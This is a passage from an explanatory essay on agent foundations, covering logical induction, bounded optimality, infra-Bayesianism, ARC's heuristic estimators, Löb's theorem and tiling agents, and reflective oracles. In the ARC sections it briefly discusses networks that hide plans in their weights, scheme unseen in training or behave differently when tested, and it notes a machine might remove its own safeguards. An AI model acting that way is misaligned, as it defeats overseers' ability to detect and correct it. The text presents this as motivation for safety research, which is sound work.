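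Researchers therefore have to supply the extra condition themselves, much as they have to choose the variables before testing whether something is an agent. They can fix the type of map in advance, test it on new inputs, and check whether the network still works without the variable they found. The last check matters most for removing a dangerous behaviour, because developers could switch the behaviour off by intervening on a parasite feature while the mechanism that normally produces it remained intact.

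## What counts as good reasoning for a mind with limited computing power?

No known method could calculate the digit of π at position 10<sup>100</sup> on any computer that people could build, so someone who has to guess whether it is a 7 should give that a probability of about 10 per cent. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because the definition of π determines the digit. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any other, so if the digit is in fact a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. The laws of probability require that whatever a statement implies is at least as probable as the statement. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7, even without having done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives this argument for a nearer digit and traces the problem to the statistician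 I. J. Good in 1950.

The usual defence of the laws of probability, that breaking them exposes people to sure losses, is just as demanding. A bookmaker who had calculated the digit could offer bets on it that were certain to make money. A person would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such bookmaker.

Realisability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, is also too strong, but for a different reason. A complete hypothesis about the world would have to include a complete description of the learner, and, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." More thinking time would help the learner work out the digit of π, but it still couldn't hold a complete hypothesis about the world.

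### The best program for the machine

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time "satisfice", meaning they search until they find an option that meets a preset standard. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £200,000. Satisficing describes many real decisions well, but it doesn't specify how high the seller should set the standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, notes that Simon never developed a general account of how a limited reasoner *ought* to decide.

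Their own answer, bounded optimality, moves the question from the decision to the program that makes it:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E, U)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that can run on the machine $M$, and $V$ measures how well program $\ell$ does on that machine in the environments $E$, according to the utility function $U$. The definition automatically accounts for computation time, because a program that computes for too long scores badly. The machine can always meet this standard, since some program in $L_M$ must be the best one.

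But bounded optimality doesn't help with the digit of π. Suppose a machine has one second to answer whether the digit is a 7, and will never face another question. The best program is then a single line, either "print yes" or "print no", but nobody knows which. Bounded optimality defines success exactly, but a designer trying to achieve it is as uncertain about the mathematics as the machine.

### A market in mathematical sentences

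Garrabrant and colleagues, who were then at MIRI or working with it, looked instead for a standard that a reasoner can meet without knowing the answers. They imagined a market that trades shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays a dollar if its sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents represents 10 per cent confidence that it is true. Each day a theorem-prover adds some newly proved sentences to a public list, and the reasoner sets new prices.

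A trader is a program that tries to profit from bad prices. Each day it reads the date and the price history and places orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

A trader can spot a mistake in the prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the ten sentences from "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9" each cost 12 cents. A trader who sells one share in each takes in $1.20 and must pay out $1, because exactly one of the sentences is true. It makes 20 cents whatever the digit is, and can do so every day if the prices stay the same.

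To define unlimited profit, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that is logically compatible with the theorems proved so far. A trader $T$ exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. $T_i$ stands for the trades on day $i$, and $W(\ldots)$ is what all the trades up to day $n$ are worth in world $W$. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum but could gain any amount. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

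This criterion relaxes the old rule against sure losses in two ways. The reasoner needs to withstand only efficient opponents, and it can lose to them as long as its total losses don't grow without limit. For example, the criterion allows a trader to make 90 cents by buying one share in "the digit is a 7" for 10 cents and being right.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. On day $n$, their algorithm does the following:

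1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all efficient ones. It makes versions of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that might take a version over its budget.
2. It combines these versions into one "supertrader", giving the version of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
3. It searches for prices at which the supertrader's orders that day could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

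The search succeeds only because every trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. If a trader could buy a share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price from 50 cents up, it would trade at every price. Continuous orders have to pass through zero between buying and selling, so at some price the trader doesn't trade. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, extends this to any number of sentences. It guarantees prices at which the supertrader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by trying one set after another.

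Over all time, the supertrader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. The supertrader makes a fixed fraction of that version's trades. Its other trades can lose at most $2 in total, which couldn't cancel an unlimited gain. The supertrader would then make an unlimited profit, which contradicts the one-dollar limit.

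### What follows from the criterion

The proofs about logical inductors mostly work by describing a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability. Every provable sentence ends at a dollar and every refutable one at zero.

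A slow theorem-prover could achieve that much by itself. Logical inductors can also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and that takes vastly longer to run on each successive number. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "given $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each $\phi_n$ is easy to write down, but the only proof may be to run the program. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any such sequence of theorems:

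$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1$$

"Logical Induction" describes a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays a dollar if its sentence is proved. If an efficient algorithm lists provable sentences, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, even if its proof won't arrive for another billion days. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and gain at least 5 cents. "Logical Induction" compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

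The digits of π at rapidly increasing positions illustrate what happens when there is no such pattern. If no strategy open to the traders can pick out which of these digits are more likely to be 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The theorem assumes this unpredictability and doesn't prove it.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the sense that, among the sentences to which they assign a probability near 80 per cent, the share that is true approaches 80 per cent, provided it converges at all. It may not converge if, for example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit decides whether each whole block is true or false. A probability of 50 per cent is sensible for each sentence. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences up to the end of that block are true, and if the next block is false, the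 share falls to 10 per cent or less by the end of it, so a good reasoner can look badly calibrated most of the time.

This is one of the most successful definitions in agent foundations by Carnap's test of fruitfulness. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that various writers had wanted in a mathematical reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and resisting exploitation, and ten more followed. They also explain that no reasoner can have all 17, because a computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit cannot also be guaranteed to become certain of every general law as it sees more of the law's instances hold.

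### No promises about any particular day

None of these theorems applies to a particular date or to one isolated digit of π. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, including a price of zero for "1 + 1 = 2", and the result would still meet the criterion.

A general timetable can't fix this, because no method can calculate one. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a date after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. But Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every sentence.

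Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't give a figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and candidate prices. To check one set of prices, the algorithm considers every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, which for 100 sentences means about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. They intend the algorithm as an ideal for handling mathematical uncertainty, as methods like AIXI's are for uncertainty about the world.

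The limit on the traders' running time matters less than it might seem, because *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that an ordinary logical inductor's prices on certain, increasingly rare days also withstand traders with exponentially more time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies a more serious gap in the theory, which puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computing a task needs. A safety researcher would want both, to know what a given machine couldn't work out.

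### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor also doesn't decide anything, including which sentence to think about next. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rational choice directly. Each hypothesis in it consists of recommended actions and promised rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards promised.

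Suppose that each day an agent can take 15 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some new, far-off digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis is that the agent should take the ticket and will earn an average of 50 cents a day. After testing this a hundred times, the agent has earned about $10 instead of $50, so it stops relying on that hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that it should take the cash and will earn 15 cents, which proves correct. If the cash offer fell to 5 cents, the agent would instead follow a hypothesis that the tickets earn an average of 10 cents. The agent ends up choosing as if each digit had a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, without calculating any of the digits in advance.

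The theory also covers agents that interact with one another. Assuming unlimited reasoning can lead to contradictions here, because each agent is part of what the other has to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", game theorists' term for a result showing that many different outcomes can be stable. The theorem describes the outcomes such agents could reach, but it isn't usually enough to predict what two particular machines will do. Like logical induction, the theory's definition is about what happens in the long run.

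### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner can get even the part of the world it understands wrong if it has no true hypothesis about the rest. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to deal with this, explains it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, using a stream of zeros and ones. Here is a version with numbers:

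| | Ones among even-numbered bits | Ones among odd-numbered bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Hypothesis B | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Truth | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

Hypothesis A is right about the even-numbered bits, but hypotheses A and B are both wrong about the odd-numbered ones. After 60 typical bits, the even-numbered ones favour A by about 11 to 1, but the odd-numbered ones favour B by about 950 to 1. A Bayesian who started with no preference now favours B by more than 80 to 1. With more data, the Bayesian becomes certain of a falsehood about the even-numbered bits because B fits the odd-numbered ones better.

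Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis leave things open. Instead of a single probability distribution, it is a set of them, such as every distribution in which 60 per cent of the even-numbered bits are ones, whatever the odd-numbered bits do. The agent then takes the action whose worst expected result across the set $\mathcal{C}$ is best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

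For the walker described earlier, carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Suppose she knows only that the chance of rain is between 0 and 30 per cent. If she averages over the range, she gets 15 per cent, so leaving the umbrella scores 8.5 and she leaves it. If she assumes the worst case, 30 per cent, leaving it scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she takes it.

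This caution guarantees that if the real chance of rain is anywhere in her range, her expected result is at least as good as the worst case she calculated. Averaging doesn't protect her in this way, because if the real chance is 30 per cent, her expected result is 7 instead of the 8.5 she calculated. The guarantee still depends on realisability, since the truth has to lie in the set, but a set that leaves most of the world undescribed is much easier to get right than a complete description.

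The value of the guarantee depends on what the set includes. If the walker allowed any chance of rain up to 100 per cent, she would carry the umbrella every day. If an agent's set included every conceivable disaster, all its actions would have the same terrible worst case, and it would have no reason to prefer any of them.

If an agent learns only by discarding the cases that its observations rule out, planning for the new worst case may conflict with the plan it made earlier. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore attach a number to each distribution that records the expected utility from the discarded cases. Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule, and sees the main novelty as combining such ideas with machine learning theory.

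Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it knows only as sets of possibilities, and proves limits on how much it loses while learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats decisions with several steps, and allows hypotheses that predict the effects of only one recommended action in each situation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements the infra-Bayesian approach for finite problems. A bound on losses can apply at a definite time, unlike the theorems about logical induction.

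Infra-Bayesianism helps less directly with the digit of π. Kosoy gives the agent a computer to experiment with, so that it learns about mathematics by running programs, much as it learns about the world by acting. The digit is then the result of an experiment that the agent doesn't have enough computing power to run.

### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has the narrower aim of estimating particular quantities, such as how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, using a reasonable amount of computing. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians guess at things they can't prove.

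Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near $x$ has a chance of about $1/\ln x$ of being prime. With no information about how $x$ and $x+2$ are related, we can treat them as independent and multiply:

$$P(x \text{ and } x+2 \text{ are prime}) \approx \frac{1}{(\ln x)^2}$$

Adding this up for every number to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs. We can improve the estimate by looking for connections between $x$ and $x+2$. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third, because $x$ isn't one. Corrections like these for all the primes raise the estimate by about 32 per cent, to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

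The same method can fail completely. It also initially predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by one below a million. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The method also assigns a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many of these pairs. Its probabilities account for chance variation but not for the possibility that the numbers are related in a way nobody has noticed.

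Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement without a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, including that its guess for a sum equals the sum of its guesses for the terms, that it accepts valid proofs, and that irrelevant or repeated arguments don't affect its guesses. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

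*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. It doesn't require every good argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose a total has two hidden parts, 5 and −5, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0. An argument that reveals only the 5 is valid, but it makes the correct guess wrong.

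### Competing with random samples

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) describes a more concrete test that ARC adopted that year. Running a network on random inputs and counting how often it misbehaves is impractical when the misbehaviour is very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

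ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an estimator with a suitable explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling, in about the same time. For example, the average of 10,000 runs will typically be off by about a hundredth of the results' standard deviation, so the estimator should do at least that well in about the time those runs take. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions.

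The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose there are about a million possible inputs, the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred random inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred known cases and answer 0.0001, until someone supplied a reason for the pattern. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse answer because it wants estimates that stay reliable even if a model detects tests and behaves differently during them.

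ARC has found mechanistic methods that match or beat sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this work to simple neural networks with many neurons in each layer. The method calculates statistics of each layer's activity from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. It is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

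These networks have random weights, though, so they haven't learned any plans they could hide. For a trained network, the estimator needs an explanation of what the network learned. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". "Mechanistic" also has no exact definition, so the central principle is still partly informal.

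*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also argues that an explanation has limited room. It has to cover any scheming by the network, which may not affect performance in training, without using up that room on the countless other details that don't affect performance. An ARC researcher replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

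### As hard as complexity theory?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics would need complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. For example, it is reasonable to give each possible value of an unknown digit of π a probability of 10 per cent only if there is no quick way to predict the digit. Complexity theorists have found it extremely hard to prove that a problem has no quick solution. Some researchers therefore worry that a full account of bounded reasoning would require settling much of complexity theory, and so couldn't be ready in time to help with advanced AI.

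Logical induction partly avoids this, as the definition of secure encryption does, by comparing the reasoner with every efficient strategy, so nobody has to know which strategy is best. This approach leaves its theorem about π conditional and gives no timetable for the reasoner's progress. A theory of what a particular machine can work out in a given time would have to address the hard questions directly.

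ARC's plan already runs into one of them. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide a plan that well, no efficient study of the finished network would reveal it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

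Another response is to start with reasoners that have unlimited computing power and leave complexity out of the theory. That might be enough to explain how an agent can be part of its world, but it would probably miss the problem of trust, because a reasoner that could check everything its successor would conclude would not need to trust it.

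## Can a reasoner trust itself or its successor?

A weak chess player who writes a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. The programmer can still expect the program to win, because they know it searches for winning moves. An AI that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites its own code, is in the same position. In a 2013 MIRI draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required any theory of trust to let an agent approve a successor from general facts about how it works, without knowing what it will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

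*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it has the chance to modify the other and doesn't want to. A property "tiles" if every version of an agent trusts the next version to keep it, so that the property repeats like tiles across a floor. Developers want safety properties to tile because a machine that starts out safe may not stay safe if it prefers to remove its own safeguards.

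The theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what a system can prove about its own proofs. This limits how far a reasoner can base trust in itself or its successor on proof, which seems the firmest basis for that trust.

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931 Gödel showed how to express claims about proofs in arithmetic. If we give every symbol a number, any statement or proof becomes one long number, much as a text file does inside a computer. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "$n$ encodes a valid proof of statement $S$" is a claim about arithmetic, just as "$n$ is divisible by 7" is. We write $\Box S$ for "some number encodes a proof of $S$".

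A statement can also refer to itself without containing a complete copy of itself. A trick due to Quine shows how in English:

> "cannot be proved when preceded by its own quotation" cannot be proved when preceded by its own quotation.

If we write the quoted words after their own quotation, we get the entire sentence, so the sentence states that it cannot be proved. Gödel constructed an arithmetical statement $G$ that works in the same way. Suppose a system proved $G$. The system can check the proof by calculation, so it would also prove "$G$ is provable", which contradicts $G$. A consistent system, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, therefore cannot prove $G$.

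Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows because the system can carry out this argument too. It can prove "if this system is consistent, then $G$". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove $G$, which no consistent system can do. So no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

A mathematician will happily say "if somebody proves this conjecture, then it is true" before anyone has found a proof. Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can rarely say this about its own proofs. Writing $T \vdash$ for "the system $T$ proves", his theorem is:

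$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } T \vdash S$$

It follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps:

1. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true".
2. Make a new system, $T^*$, by adding the axiom "$S$ is false" to $T$.
3. $T^*$ can now prove that $T$ does not prove $S$, because otherwise $S$ would be true.
4. If $T$ does not prove $S$, adding "$S$ is false" cannot lead to a contradiction, since deriving a contradiction from "$S$ is false" is a way of proving $S$. $T^*$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves that $T^*$ is consistent.
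5. By Gödel's second theorem, $T^*$ must be inconsistent.
6. Adding "$S$ is false" to $T$ therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that $T$ proves $S$.

A system can therefore vouch for its proofs of $S$ only if it can already prove $S$, when the assurance is no longer needed.

### Why each generation must be weaker

The simplest case in *Tiling Agents* is an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Imagine a program that controls a greenhouse and has to keep the plants alive. Its rule is:

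$$\text{take action } b \text{ only if } T \vdash (b \rightarrow \text{the plants survive})$$

One available action is to hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same system $T$. The first program might argue that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that the plants survive if it does, so the plants will survive. This argument assumes that what $T$ proves about the plants' survival is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can justify that assumption only for actions that it can already prove safe. The first program would have to do the successor's reasoning itself, proving the safety of everything the successor might do. It cannot approve the successor on general grounds, even though both follow the same rule.

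The designers could give the first program a stronger system, $T_1$, which consists of $T$ and extra axioms stating that whatever $T$ proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses $T$. But that successor cannot approve another program that uses $T$, so two handovers need a stronger starting system than $T_1$, and each further handover needs a stronger one again. The chain could be long, since the designers could start a billion levels up. But each program would have a weaker proof system than the one that built it, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make successors stronger. The last program could not approve any successor of this kind, even a copy of itself with a small bug fixed.

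Another repair changes what the program has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* describes a program that must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in the line of successors to take the chocolate. If the program accepts a successor only when it can prove that the successor and all later ones will take the chocolate, it rejects a copy of itself, as the greenhouse program did.

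The repair is to redefine a "good" program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The program then accepts exactly the successors it can prove to be good. To accept a copy of itself, it has to show that anything the copy accepts is provably good, which is trivial because the copy follows the same rule.

But the program has proved only that proofs will exist, not that its distant successors will take the chocolate. A designer who already believes that the proof system is reliable can draw that conclusion, but the program can't. The repair is also brittle, because the program still rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

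### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove, and as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that a reasoner can hold almost completely accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Their condition says that for any statement $S$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$:

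$$\text{if } a < P(S) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(S) < b\big) = 1$$

A good test is the statement "this statement has a probability below 0.5". If its probability were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that the probability was below 0.5, and therefore certain of the statement, so the probability would have to be 1. If the probability were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that the statement was false, so the probability would have to be 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5. The reasoner can then be certain that the probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but it never becomes certain which side of 0.5 the probability is on, and this uncertainty prevents the paradox. However, the proof shows only that such probabilities exist, and no practical method can calculate them.

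Logical inductors are computable reasoners whose beliefs are prices in a market for mathematical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that they learn to trust their own future prices. Suppose a logical inductor will be able to price a sentence much more accurately after a year of calculation. If it assumes that next year's price will be at least 90 cents, it will value the sentence today at about 90 cents or more. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the inductor never becomes certain that its axioms are consistent, though over time it becomes nearly certain that they have no *short* proof of a contradiction.

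Like everything proved about logical inductors, this holds only in the long run, so the theorem doesn't give a day from which the inductor's trust in itself is justified. It also covers only trust in beliefs, whereas an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself needs to trust its future choices.

Demski and colleagues study the choices of agents that follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version picks a complete policy, a plan for every situation, in a single calculation. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent, there is another that never rewrites anything but behaves just as the rewritten agent would. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the second policy does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this short proof unsatisfying because one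 calculation settles every decision, so no version of the agent ever has to trust another. No powerful agent could work out all its future decisions at once, either.

Another version makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic but leads to coordination failures. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other press is red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 when it could have had $10, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

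The theorem for this version must therefore assume that such cases don't occur. It also limits each rewrite to a single future decision. With these restrictions, the agent needs to know only the rule by which it will decide later, not what it will decide, as the Vingean principle requires. However, the theorem also assumes that the agent never underestimates how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly violates the principle.

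### Oracles that toss a coin

Agents also have to reason about other agents who are reasoning about them. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each can read the other's code, each might run the other to predict its move. But then the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

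In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution, the reflective oracle, which is the imaginary device that reflective AIXI relies on. Any program can query it about whether some program, including one that uses the oracle itself, has more than a given probability of producing a given output. The oracle must return yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may return a random answer if the two are equal.

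That exception is what removes the paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to print "heads", and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts:

| Oracle's answer | What the program prints | Chance of heads | Does the answer fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always tails | 0 per cent | No |
| Always no | Always heads | 100 per cent | No |
| Yes half the time, at random | Heads half the time | 50 per cent | Yes, since either answer is allowed at exactly 50 per cent |

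Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that the oracle can have a set of answers that fits every program at once. Nobody can use the oracle to find out whether a program ever stops, so it does not contradict Turing's theorem. If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs, and the person asking cannot tell. In matching pennies, each player can ask the oracle about the other player instead of running it, and the answers are consistent if both choose at random.

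### A grain of truth

Reflective oracles helped to solve an older problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and learn about one another by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players' behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, provided that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is the realisability assumption again, with other learners as the environment.

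The condition is hard to meet because it is circular. My best strategy depends on what I believe about yours, and you must have considered that strategy possible. AIXI doesn't meet the condition because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. If two AIXIs played each other, each would have ruled out the other.

Very small sets of strategies can contain a grain of truth. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose both players repeat this game and consider only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round and then defect forever, or defect forever as soon as anyone else does. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also one of them. But these players could never learn to play against someone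 who, for example, forgives. For larger sets, game theorists mostly proved that a grain of truth was impossible.

In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set of strategies that works, namely those a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. The set includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues gave cleaner proofs and solved Kalai and Lehrer's original version of the problem, which the 2016 paper had not stated or proved quite correctly.

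The old impossibility theorems still hold, but this set does not meet their assumptions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for instance, considered adding a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. The two sides of the coin would then almost never be equally good, so a rational player would have no reason to choose at random. The players would either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit what they predicted. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind. The oracle's answers also affect the players' beliefs, and can make the two sides exactly equal in value.

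Their strongest result covers players who don't know the rules of the game, or even that there are other players. Each player uses Thompson sampling: it picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to how likely it seems, acts on it for a while, then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is close to the best reply to the others approaches 100 per cent over time.

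Wyeth and colleagues also show that no imaginary device is needed, because these strategies can be *limit-computable*. This means that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settle as close as we like to the right value, although we generally cannot tell when they have. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable. We guess "no" while it is running and change to "yes" if it stops, but even after a century of running, the guess might still change. The result proves that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but it does not provide an algorithm whose guesses we could rely on at a particular moment.

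Reflective oracles also don't help much with trusting a smarter successor, because an agent with a reflective oracle can look up how likely its successor is to take each action. It never has to judge a successor it cannot predict.

### An agent that predicts itself

Planning usually means searching through one's possible future choices, but someone deciding whether to join a gym might do better to forecast how often they will actually go. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later behaviour and the environment's, then chooses the action that looks best now. Their argument that it learns to act well assumed that its own strategy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues supplied a set of strategies that includes the agent's own.

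*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this into a theory of agents whose hypotheses each describe an entire universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent's beliefs about itself are connected to its beliefs about the rest of the world, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to the copy making the same choice, its expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ for defecting. Cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Under standard game theory, which treats the two choices as independent, the agent should defect.

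The agent can expect the other player to be similar without being told. Like AIXI, it gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can describe, and a universe containing the same program twice has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated programs. The paper proves that these starting beliefs always link an agent's behaviour to its environment to some degree. It uses reflective oracles to give the agents a grain of truth, and shows that they come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs.

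The equilibrium is subjective because the agents learn to predict only what actually happens. An agent that always defects never sees what its copy would have done if the agent had cooperated, so it could be wrong about this forever and still be in equilibrium.

### What remains for systems that learn

Löb's theorem probably doesn't prevent AI systems from improving themselves, because modern systems don't act on proofs. A language model can edit its own tools without showing that its proof system is sound. But the theorem was only one obstacle to justified trust, and if proof isn't required, it is still unclear what should justify trust instead.

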